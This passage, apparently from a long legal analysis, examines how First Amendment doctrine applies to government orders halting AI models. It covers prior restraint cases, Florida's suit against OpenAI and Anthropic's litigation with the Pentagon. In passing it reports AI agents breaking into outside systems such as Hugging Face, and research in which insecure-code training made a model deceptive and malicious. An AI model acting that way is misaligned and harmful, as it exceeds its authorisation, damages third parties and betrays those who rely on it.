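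*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) is even more favourable to the government. A sheriff's deputy in New York State saw customers having sex and prostitutes soliciting in an adult bookshop, and officials sought to close the building for a year under a public health law. The owners argued that this would also stop them from selling books. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the First Amendment did not apply, because prostitution is not expression and the owners could sell the same books elsewhere. On this view, an official who shuts down a model that breaks into computers does not have to meet even the *O'Brien* test.

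The comparison works well for an agent that breaks into a network but poorly for a chatbot. Officials who object to a chatbot usually object to something it writes, whereas the books had nothing to do with the prostitution. The bookseller could also reopen at another address, but a developer could not get around a halt order by moving. The justices limited their ruling to penalties for conduct with no expressive element. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, added that the First Amendment would apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop because of its books. Cloud Books eventually won in New York's highest court under the state constitution, so a developer facing a state order might have a similar defence.

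### Why the reason for an order matters

Some rules are content-based on their face, such as the church sign rule in *Reed*. A halt order may name only a model and no subject matter, so a judge has to look at why officials issued it. Under *Reed*, a rule with neutral wording is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of the speech, or adopted it because it disliked the message.

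An order not to release a model is content-neutral if the agency's reason is that the data centre would overload the local power grid, because that reason does not depend on the model's answers. If the agency issues the order because it thinks the model favours the opposition party, the order discriminates by viewpoint and will almost certainly fail. If the agency fears that the model will teach people to make nerve gas, the order is probably content-based, because the harm comes from what a reader learns.

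The government could try to argue that the nerve gas order is content-neutral by citing *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). In that case, the Supreme Court let a city keep adult cinemas away from homes because the city's concern was crime and property values nearby, not the films. But the Court has since said that the effect of speech on its audience does not count as this kind of side effect. Basing the order on a general law would not help either. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the state had convicted a man under an ordinary law against disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with a vulgar slogan against the draft. The Court reversed the conviction because the state was punishing him for the words.

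Hacking falls between these examples. Fable 5 wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a software flaw. A security engineer could read the code to understand the flaw, which makes a ban look content-based, but an attacker could run it without reading it. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning about DeCSS, officials who halt a model because of its hacking abilities can reasonably argue for the milder test, as long as their evidence concerns what attackers can do with the model and not what readers can learn from it.

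### The four kinds of order

A ban on publishing research is the clearest kind of prior restraint. Mark and Scher call it a "classic" restraint, and a licensing requirement an "administrative" one. They note that classifying a paper restrains no one until the government enforces the classification, for instance by asking a judge to stop publication, as it did with the Pentagon Papers. The government would then have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, which they think would take hard evidence. In September 2025 they wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated any destructive power. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into outside computer systems. Those incidents show that the danger from agents is real, but not that publishing a particular paper would cause immediate damage.

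A ban on publishing weights fits the *Alexander* definition of a prior restraint only if weights are speech. The government could take a middle position and argue that the ban regulates the manner of distribution, since the developer could still offer the model as a hosted service and the public would lose very few of its answers. That argument is reasonable for most users, but not for researchers who need to look inside the model or for a developer that cannot afford to host it.

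Suspending hosted access stops far more speech because it blocks every answer, and officials would have to justify that breadth even under *O'Brien*. They could argue that filters had failed, but that argument weakens once a new filter works.

Courts apply the *Freedman* rules to a licensing scheme if the agency's tests are content-based, and the looser *Thomas* rules if they are not. Mark and Scher expect a mixture. They warn that an outright moratorium would be closer to a classic prior restraint than licensing would, because licensing gives the developer a way to get approval.

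### Withdrawing a model and blocking a launch

An order to withdraw a model can be a *prior* restraint even if the model has already been released. With hosted access, the order forbids answers that the model has not yet given. Near had also published several issues before the judge stopped him. An order can also be a prior restraint when the weights have already been published. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), a Chicago group had already handed out leaflets accusing an estate agent of frightening white homeowners into selling. A judge banned further leafleting, and the Supreme Court treated the ban as a prior restraint and lifted it.

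*Alexander* is little help to the government in defending a withdrawal order. The government could call the order a punishment, for example because the developer had lied to a safety agency. But the justices stressed that Alexander could go back to selling the same films, whereas a developer under a withdrawal order cannot go back to supplying the same model. The government could also punish the lie with a fine instead.

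Halt orders issued before and after a model's release differ mainly in the evidence available. Before release, officials and the developer have only test results and predictions. After release, officials can cite actual misuse, and the developer can cite millions of harmless conversations. Blocking a release also leaves fewer people able to complain, because nobody has yet built a business on the model or learned what it could do for them.

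A ban on releasing a model's weights would work before publication, but the government would have to rely on a forecast of harm. After publication, the government may be able to prove that the model is dangerous, but copies are already on other people's computers, so Burger's question about whether a ban would prevent the harm becomes hard to answer. A judge who insists on proof of actual harm would in effect rule out the only order that could prevent it. Courts have not yet had to decide how far to rely on a forecast in such a case.

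### Designing a licence for models

Vagle wants First Amendment protections in any licence for weights. The cases suggest that the law would have to define the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal and say how the agency measures them, so that the agency could not refuse a licence merely because release was against the public interest. The law would also have to set a deadline, and if the agency neither approved the model nor went to court by then, the developer could release it. In court, the agency would have to prove the danger.

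Mark and Scher want similar features: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They suggest borrowing the definitions of dangerous abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic already use in their safety policies, because a court would more easily find such a rule narrow. But their requirement that developers demonstrate safety before release conflicts with *Freedman* if the agency can refuse whenever it remains unconvinced. One solution would be to require the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, but leave the agency to prove that those results justify a refusal.

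Another objection is that safety rules may change what models say about unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Safety training can also worsen a model's political bias. A developer that retrains a model to pass a government test might therefore change its views by accident. Mark and Scher answer that the rules aim to prevent catastrophic misuse, unlike the censorship that makes the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 avoid the Tiananmen Square protests. That is a good answer to a charge of censorship, but under *O'Brien* even an accidental burden on speech must be no greater than necessary. An agency could reduce the problem by testing for dangerous abilities and letting developers decide how to remove them.

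Under these safeguards, an agency that missed its deadline would have to allow the release of even a dangerous model, and if the weights were published, the mistake would be permanent. Congress could give the agency more staff, or let a judge extend the deadline for a stated reason. Giving the agency unlimited time would be constitutionally risky, because the lack of a time limit was one of the defects in Maryland's law.

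### Florida's request for an injunction against OpenAI

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). He says the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). He also wants the court to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT, stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, and restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

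The request is part of a lawsuit that Uthmeier filed in June. Its grounds include unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A federal judge returned the suit to state court in September, Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

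Uthmeier relies on the dangerous-product argument. In the motion, quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), he calls ChatGPT a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" and cites break-ins by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. The First Amendment binds states as well as the federal government, so the court would have to decide whether the case is closer to *Near* or to *Arcara*, both of which arose from nuisance laws. The break-ins resemble the conduct in *Arcara*, but the chatbot's use of the word "I" is much closer to speech, and a ban on it would be hard to defend as a rule about conduct.

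The request to halt development is harder to classify. Training a model communicates nothing, so a judge might treat a ban on training as a rule about conduct, although it would also prevent any output the finished model might have produced. The exception for independent guardrails would turn the injunction into something like a licence. The judge would have to say who approves the guardrails, by what standard and by when, or OpenAI could object that the approver had the same unlimited discretion as the mayor of Lakewood. A temporary injunction adds to the difficulty because it would restrain OpenAI before a trial had established any of the facts.

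Uthmeier argues that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits and asked the government to "tie them to the mast". If OpenAI agreed to an order, it would have little ground to complain later. But publicly supporting regulation does not waive a company's constitutional rights, and OpenAI cannot waive its users' rights.

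## How national security justifications have fared in court

When federal officials halt an AI model, they will nearly always say that national security requires it, as Lutnick did in June 2026. Judges usually defer to such claims because officials have access to intelligence and expertise that courts lack. But the government has lost several well-known cases in which it predicted serious harm.

### The Pentagon Papers

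In June 1971 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* began printing extracts from a classified history of American decision-making in Vietnam, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, four days after hearing argument. The three-paragraph joint opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. All nine justices wrote separately, and they disagreed about what would meet that burden.

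Later judges have relied most on Justice Potter Stewart's opinion. Stewart agreed with officials that publishing some of the documents would be against the national interest, but he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its ...". Read literally, this test excludes mere risks, as well as harms that depend on several later choices by other people, take years to develop, or can be undone.

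Only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion, so the test never had a majority. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea, and he would not have allowed even a temporary order based on "surmise or conjecture". Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas rejected prior restraints altogether. By Justia's count, at least five and perhaps six justices thought a prior restraint could sometimes be constitutional.

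White's own opinion may be more useful to an AI developer. He was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but the government had cited no statute allowing it to stop a newspaper. It relied on the President's inherent powers over defence and foreign affairs, which White did not accept as sufficient, at least without "express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". In 1917 Congress had removed from the Espionage Act a clause that would have let the President ban the publication of defence information in wartime. Before the dispute in *Youngstown*, it similarly refused to let presidents seize plants. White also doubted that an injunction would achieve much, because the newspapers had already printed part of the history and many people had copies.

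### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later the government did have a statute, the Atomic Energy Act. *The Progressive* had sent the Energy Department a draft article on the hydrogen bomb by freelance writer Howard Morland and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. They replied that parts of it were secret under the act and asked the magazine to remove them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

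In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction against publishing the technical passages. He thought the Pentagon Papers were different because they were historical and the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment. The "most vital" difference, in his view, was that the Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing nuclear weapons data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He said he would have granted the injunction even without the statute.

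Morland said his information was already public. Warren compared the article with the published literature, relying on sworn statements from experts such as the physicist Hans Bethe, and concluded that it contained important concepts he could not find elsewhere. He also thought an author could create something new by choosing and combining public facts, and gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The government could make a similar argument about a language model, which can combine scattered publications far faster than Morland could.

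Warren admitted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement with the article's help, because the work needs heavy industry and many scientists, but he thought the article might save a medium-sized country some time by steering it away from dead ends. He weighed the serious damage he would do to press freedom by wrongly stopping the magazine against the chance that wrongly letting it publish would help to cause a nuclear war.

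This comparison is the weakest part of Warren's reasoning. A judge who considers only how bad the worst outcome would be, and not how likely it is, will side with the government whenever it predicts a catastrophe. Warren said the government had met Stewart's test, but it is hard to argue that an article that "could" speed up another country's weapons programme will surely cause immediate damage.

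The injunction against Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb lasted about six months, until other newspapers had published the secret, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. When the government asked the court to drop the case, it also asked it to keep protecting the government's sealed evidence, some of which the government called more sensitive than the article, according to a press report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. A lawsuit over a dangerous AI model could create the same problem, since the government might have to describe exactly how to misuse the model.

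### Promises of secrecy and help for terrorist groups

Frank Snepp, a CIA officer in Vietnam, had promised in writing not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without showing it to the CIA. The government did not claim the book contained secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still let the government take his profits and required him to submit future manuscripts for review. The majority discussed the First Amendment only in a footnote.

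Snepp made his promise in return for a job that gave him access to secrets. Morland and the newspapers had promised nothing, and neither has an ordinary AI developer. A developer that receives classified information from the government to test its models is in a weaker position. If it agrees in return to let officials review what it publishes about the tests, a court might well hold it to that agreement. Treating the agreement as permission to block the model would be a much larger step.

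*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) resembles a dispute over what a chatbot may teach. A federal statute makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the State Department lists as terrorist organisations. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach one of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The government argued that the statute regulated conduct, so intermediate scrutiny was enough. Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, because whether the group broke the law depended on what it said. The statute barred it from teaching a specialised skill but not from sharing general knowledge.

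In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), Chief Justice John Roberts applied a more demanding test than the government had sought, and the government still won 6–3. He accepted the judgment of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful training could help a terrorist group by making it look legitimate and freeing its resources for violence. He did not require concrete evidence that this particular training would do so, because officials must often act on an "informed judgment" about threats. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, saying the government had not shown how lessons in international law would lead to terrorism.

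Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010) shows that the government can sometimes restrict the teaching of a skill because of what the student may do with it. But the statute covered only work done for or in coordination with listed foreign groups, and Chief Justice Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could apply the same rule to domestic organisations. A law against knowingly providing an AI model's services to a terrorist group would fit this precedent, but an order that stops a model from answering everyone would not.

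### The TikTok law

A California company runs TikTok in the United States, but its ultimate parent is ByteDance, which has operations in China and must assist Chinese intelligence agencies. In 2024 Congress passed a law barring app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States starting January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance gave up control of it. The government argued that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users and secretly change which videos they saw.

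TikTok and some of its users first sued in the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the divest-or-ban law in December 2024. The judges rejected the government's comparison with *Arcara*, a case about prostitution in a bookshop, because Congress had singled out a company engaged in expression. The majority assumed that strict scrutiny applied because the government's worry about manipulated videos referred to content. Few laws pass that test, but the majority held that this one did.

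The judges' deference to the government explains much of the result. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States, but the judges accepted its prediction that ByteDance would comply if China asked it to, partly because the company had already censored content in other countries at China's request. TikTok had offered a security agreement under which the American company Oracle would inspect its source code and the government could order a temporary shutdown in some situations. The judges treated whether this would work as a matter of judgment, not fact. Officials had held dozens of meetings about the agreement over more than two years, and the court would not override their conclusion that they could not trust ByteDance to keep it.

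The D.C. Circuit majority in the TikTok case said it deferred to the government only on the facts, not on the meaning of the First Amendment. In practice this left TikTok little room to argue, since strict scrutiny depends on the factual question of whether a milder measure would work. The law professor Eric Goldman warns in *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway* against giving up free speech now to prevent a speculative harm later.

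In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court also upheld the law, without dissent, but reasoned more cautiously. It was unsure whether the First Amendment applied, because Congress had regulated who owned TikTok rather than what anyone said on it. The Court assumed without deciding that the Amendment did apply, and used intermediate scrutiny.

In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it considered the divest-or-ban law content-neutral. The law targeted foreign control, and TikTok could not have escaped it by showing different videos. The government's interest in protecting personal data was also unrelated to content. TikTok argued that the government's other justification, preventing covert manipulation of content, was content-based and should trigger strict scrutiny. The Court did not resolve that argument because it found that Congress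 would have passed the law for data protection alone.

Intermediate scrutiny made the rest of the case easier for the government, and the Court noted that a sale would lift the ban. The justices gave "substantial respect" to the government's prediction that China might use TikTok's data, even if it had not yet done so. They relied only on the public record, not the classified evidence. They also stressed that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

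Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral. He was glad that the Court had not endorsed the government's worry about covert manipulation, because what one person calls manipulation, another may call editorial discretion. An official who halted an AI model because it might subtly influence its users would face the same objection.

### WeChat and TikTok in 2020

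President Trump tried to ban TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat by executive order in August 2020. Six weeks later, the Commerce Department listed the transactions it would forbid, and its secretary said WeChat would be shut down in the United States "for all practical purposes". American WeChat users sued, and in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat ban nationwide the day before it was due to start.

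One of the users, Elaine Peng, ran a mental health charity for Chinese speakers. It had more than 400 clients, most of whom were elderly, spoke little English, or both, and could not easily switch to another app. China also blocks most Western messaging services, so many users had no other way to reach their relatives there. Beeler found serious questions about whether the ban amounted to a prior restraint. She also thought that even if the ban was content-neutral, it was likely to burden far more speech than necessary.

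The judge in the WeChat case accepted that China's activities raised significant security concerns. But the government had plenty of evidence about China, only "modest" evidence about WeChat itself, and very little evidence that banning the app for everyone would address the danger. The government could have kept WeChat off its own devices, as Australia's defence department had done. Her ruling is weaker authority than the TikTok decisions because she found only that the users had raised serious questions, not that they would probably win.

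Other judges blocked the TikTok ban without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked part of the ban in September and the remaining restrictions in December. Between those two rulings, a federal court in Pennsylvania granted an injunction to three TikTok users in *Marland v. Trump* (2020). These rulings relied on IEEPA's exemptions for informational materials and personal communication. *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) explains that the Pennsylvania judge was not convinced by the government's argument that so broad an exemption would stop the President from dealing with a security threat.

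TikTok won in 2020 and lost in 2025, though the alleged threat was much the same. By 2025 Congress had voted for the restriction, officials had studied the app for years, and a sale would have avoided the ban. Lutnick's directive more closely resembles the 2020 bans. He applied a general statute to two named models by letter, Congress had made no findings about them, and a change of owner would not have avoided the restriction.

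### Technical data for weapons

The State Department's arms export rules require a licence to share technical data about any item on the official weapons list with a foreign person, even one inside the United States. The Ninth Circuit has mostly upheld these rules. In 1978 it read the law as covering only data significantly and directly related to a listed item. In 2012 it treated the rules as content-neutral and upheld the conviction of Chi Mak, an engineer who had tried to send data on naval technology to China.

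Stagg, a law firm that specialises in export controls, wanted to use examples of technical data from books and libraries in its lectures and free online materials. The State Department had suggested in public notices that a speaker might need a licence if the government had never approved the original publication, or if the speaker combined public data into something new. Stagg sued, pointing out that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought refusal "advisable".

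In 2016, a district judge denied Stagg a preliminary injunction. She thought that an injunction covering all privately produced data would seriously harm national security. She also refused a narrower one because Stagg had not said which data it wanted to use, so she assumed that using the data would cause serious harm. A judge might make the same assumption about an AI model if its developer refuses to describe the model's abilities in court.

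In *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020), the Second Circuit gave the firm most of what it wanted without ruling on the Constitution. The rules plainly exempt information that anyone can find in a bookshop or library, whether or not the government approved its release, and the exemption still applies when someone merely compiles that information. Stagg therefore needed no licence and had no live dispute. The court did not decide whether the exemption covers an expert who combines public data to apply it to a weapon, which a user might also ask a language model to do. The State Department thinks such work can create new controlled data.

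### Secrecy orders on national security letters

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand customer records from a phone or internet company without a judge's approval. It can also forbid the company to reveal that it received the letter. Nicholas Merrill, who owned a small internet company in New York, got such a letter in 2004 and challenged it under the name "John Doe" because he could not lawfully identify himself.

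In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit kept the system of secrecy orders but required the government, when a company objects to an order, to start a court case promptly and show a good reason to fear harm. The court also struck down the part of the statute that required judges to treat a senior official's statement about the danger as conclusive. Congress largely adopted these changes in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the revised law under strict scrutiny in 2017.

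The courts accepted secrecy orders partly because a company under such an order has to conceal only what it learned from the government's investigation. It can still criticise the FBI in general terms and carry on its business. An order against releasing a model, by contrast, restricts something the developer made itself. The procedure for secrecy orders is a more useful precedent for AI than the result, because it shows that courts can require the government to go before a judge quickly even when the evidence is secret. A developer ordered both to withdraw a model and to stay silent about the reason could demand at least the same prompt review.

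### What separates the wins from the losses

The government has usually won when Congress had approved the kind of restriction at issue, as with nuclear data, terrorist groups and TikTok. It lost when it relied on the President's inherent powers in 1971 and on a general emergency statute in 2020. In *Snepp*, it won without such a statute, but it had a signed promise. A statute helps because Congress defines what officials may restrict, and because judges have less reason to suspect that one official is acting out of anger or convenience. That suspicion is central to the separate dispute over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. A statute is not enough by itself, as *Doe* shows.

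Specific evidence matters more than the size of the alleged threat. In the WeChat case, nobody denied that Chinese espionage was serious, but the government could not connect it closely enough to a ban on the app. In the TikTok case, the government was still predicting what China might do, but it could describe the data the app collected, ByteDance's legal duties and years of failed negotiations. Judges accept predictions if the facts behind them concern the product or speaker that the government wants to restrict.

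Restricting a service is easier to defend than restricting information, because the government can more often find a reason unrelated to content. It avoided strict scrutiny in the TikTok case by giving such a reason. The WeChat users won even though the government gave one there too, because many had no adequate substitute for the app. For a hosted AI model, the government would need a similar reason, such as the risk that a foreign power could take customers' files from the developer's servers. It would not have one if its concern was what the model tells people.

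Foreign control helped the government's case against TikTok because it gave Congress a reason to single out one company and officials a reason to distrust that company's promises. The government could make the same arguments against a hosted service run by China's DeepSeek, but they hardly apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. Lutnick's concern was about an American company's foreign customers, and courts have not treated an American speaker as untrustworthy merely because some of its audience is foreign.

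Courts disagree most about material already available elsewhere. Justice White thought it pointless to stop the newspapers when so many people had copies, and the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* for that reason. But Karn and Corley both lost although anyone could find their code on the internet, and the Supreme Court said in TikTok's case that the government need not solve a whole problem at once. The results differ mainly because a ban that prevents nothing is unconstitutional under Justice Stewart's test, while intermediate scrutiny can allow a ban that makes the harm somewhat less likely.

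### A model that helps with cyberattacks

In the dispute over Fable 5, the reported bypass gave the government more specific evidence than it had against WeChat, though Anthropic's tests of other models cast doubt on how much the bypass mattered. A judge in the D.C. Circuit could not simply apply the court's reasoning about TikTok's security agreement. Officials studied that agreement for two years before rejecting it because they did not trust ByteDance, whereas the two weeks of talks with Anthropic began only after Lutnick issued the directive.

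The government's case would be much stronger if a model had already broken into a hospital's network, or if it could find security flaws that no other available model could. The government could then argue that it was restricting a tool, not a message, and ask for intermediate scrutiny. It would still have to explain why it could not just require the developer to vet customers who use the model for hacking. If it tried to stop a scientific paper on the model's methods instead, it would have to meet something like Stewart's test. That would be hard, because an attacker would still have to read the paper, build or adapt a model, choose a target and succeed.

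### A model that helps with biological weapons

A biological threat is closer to the one in *Progressive*. In 1979, the scientists who advised Warren to try mediation also warned him that work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish. Warren would probably have found the possible harm decisive because it is enormous and irreversible.

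But his reasoning would not settle the case for the government. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for dangerous biology in AI models, so a judge who agreed with White would hesitate to rule for the government. It would also have to show what the model adds to textbooks, published papers and other chatbots. A test in which people with the model succeed at a dangerous task, and similar people with only the internet fail, would be good evidence. A transcript of an alarming answer would prove much less, particularly if the answer was wrong or came from a public source.

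Even if tests show that a model gives correct instructions for a weapon, a user still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to build it, just as a country with Morland's article still needed an industry to build a hydrogen bomb. Judge Warren thought it enough that the article might save time, while Justices Stewart and Brennan wanted near certainty of immediate harm. An order based on a model's dangerous answers would probably be content-based, as a ban on nerve gas instructions would be, so the government could not count on the lenient test applied in the TikTok case. It might still win under a stricter test, as it did in *Humanitarian Law Project*, but the listed groups in that case had a record of violence, and most chatbot users do not.

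Here too, the government would find it easier to defend a ban on publishing the weights than the shutdown of a hosted service. But it would have to seek the ban before release, based only on test results. The Supreme Court did not decide in either the Pentagon Papers case or the TikTok case how much of the uncertainty left by such tests a judge should accept.

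## Orders that punish a developer for its speech

Officials violate the First Amendment if their actual reason for halting a model is to punish the developer for something it said, even if they also have good security grounds. Lawyers call this retaliation. The developer does not have to prove that its model is speech, because the claim concerns the company's own statements, such as an executive's essay or testimony to Congress. Anthropic brought such a claim against the Pentagon in two federal courts in 2026, and won in one in August and lost in the other a month later.

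### What a developer has to prove

Fred Doyle, a schoolteacher in Ohio, lost his job after telling a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board cited both the call and obscene gestures it said he had made at pupils. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Doyle had to prove that his speech was protected and was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would have let him go anyway, and it did so when the case returned to the lower courts.

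The speaker must also have suffered harm serious enough to discourage an ordinary person from speaking. A ban on a developer's main product easily qualifies, so a dispute over a halt order would mostly be about whether the developer's speech caused it. The government has to show that it would have issued the order without the speech, not merely that it could have. An official who knew about a model's dangers for months, and did nothing until the developer criticised him, would struggle to show this.

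### Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that discussed both dangers, and newspapers reported on the negotiations.

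On February 24 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened otherwise to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label on social media and forbade anyone who does business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

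Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with the two social media orders, in a federal district court in San Francisco. Challenges to designations under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

Declining a contract term is not obviously speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that Anthropic's refusal was not speech, but that its retaliation claim could still succeed. The Pentagon could hold the refusal against Anthropic but not its public criticism, so both courts had to separate the two.

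### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures with a preliminary injunction on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, finding that the important facts were undisputed. Her reasons are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Lin found direct evidence of motive in what officials wrote. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also thought it made little sense to announce the punishment on social media before starting the formal process, unless officials wanted to make an example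 of the company.

The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the government had said in another filing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the terms would not have spared the company. Second, the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and praised its work, and nobody recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

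Officials' other conduct did not suggest that they feared sabotage either. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. The day after it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The email was not in the government's official record, but Lin could consider it because judges hearing constitutional claims may look beyond that record. This rule could matter a great deal in challenges to export orders, because Congress has barred most ordinary judicial review of them.

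On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its legal right to compete for federal work. Together, these harms entitled the company to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, unless there was an emergency. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in a 1971 case about a Wisconsin police chief who had posted a notice in liquor shops that named a woman as an excessive drinker and barred the shops from selling to her.

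Lin thought a hearing would have made a difference because the Michael memo contained a basic technical mistake. According to the memo, Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government did not dispute evidence that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. Officials showed no urgency that would justify skipping the hearing, and they could not claim a need for secrecy because they later filed their whole record on the public docket.

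Anthropic lost one constitutional claim. It had argued, citing *Youngstown*, that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected the claim, citing *Dalton*, because Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked constitutional authority of his own. A developer challenging a halt order may therefore find it easier to prove a bad motive than a violation of the separation of powers.

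### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

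On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that excluding the company was a serious enough penalty, but he did not find that the advocacy had caused the exclusion.

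Katsas relied mainly on the timeline, in a passage that the law professor Eugene Volokh reproduces in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. Negotiations continued after Amodei's January essay, and Hegseth acted only after Anthropic rejected his deadline. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post was "pungent", but he read it as a complaint about the refusal because Hegseth described Anthropic's behaviour as a textbook case of "how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

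Katsas also rejected the due process claim. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon postpone notice for urgent national security reasons, and he held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to object. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3 and that Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision.

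Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. She did not reach the First Amendment question, so no appeals judge has yet accepted Anthropic's retaliation claim.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges or the full court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favouring the executive. If it agrees to rehear this one,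 the September ruling could lose its force, as Bernstein's victory did in 1999.

### Why the courts disagreed

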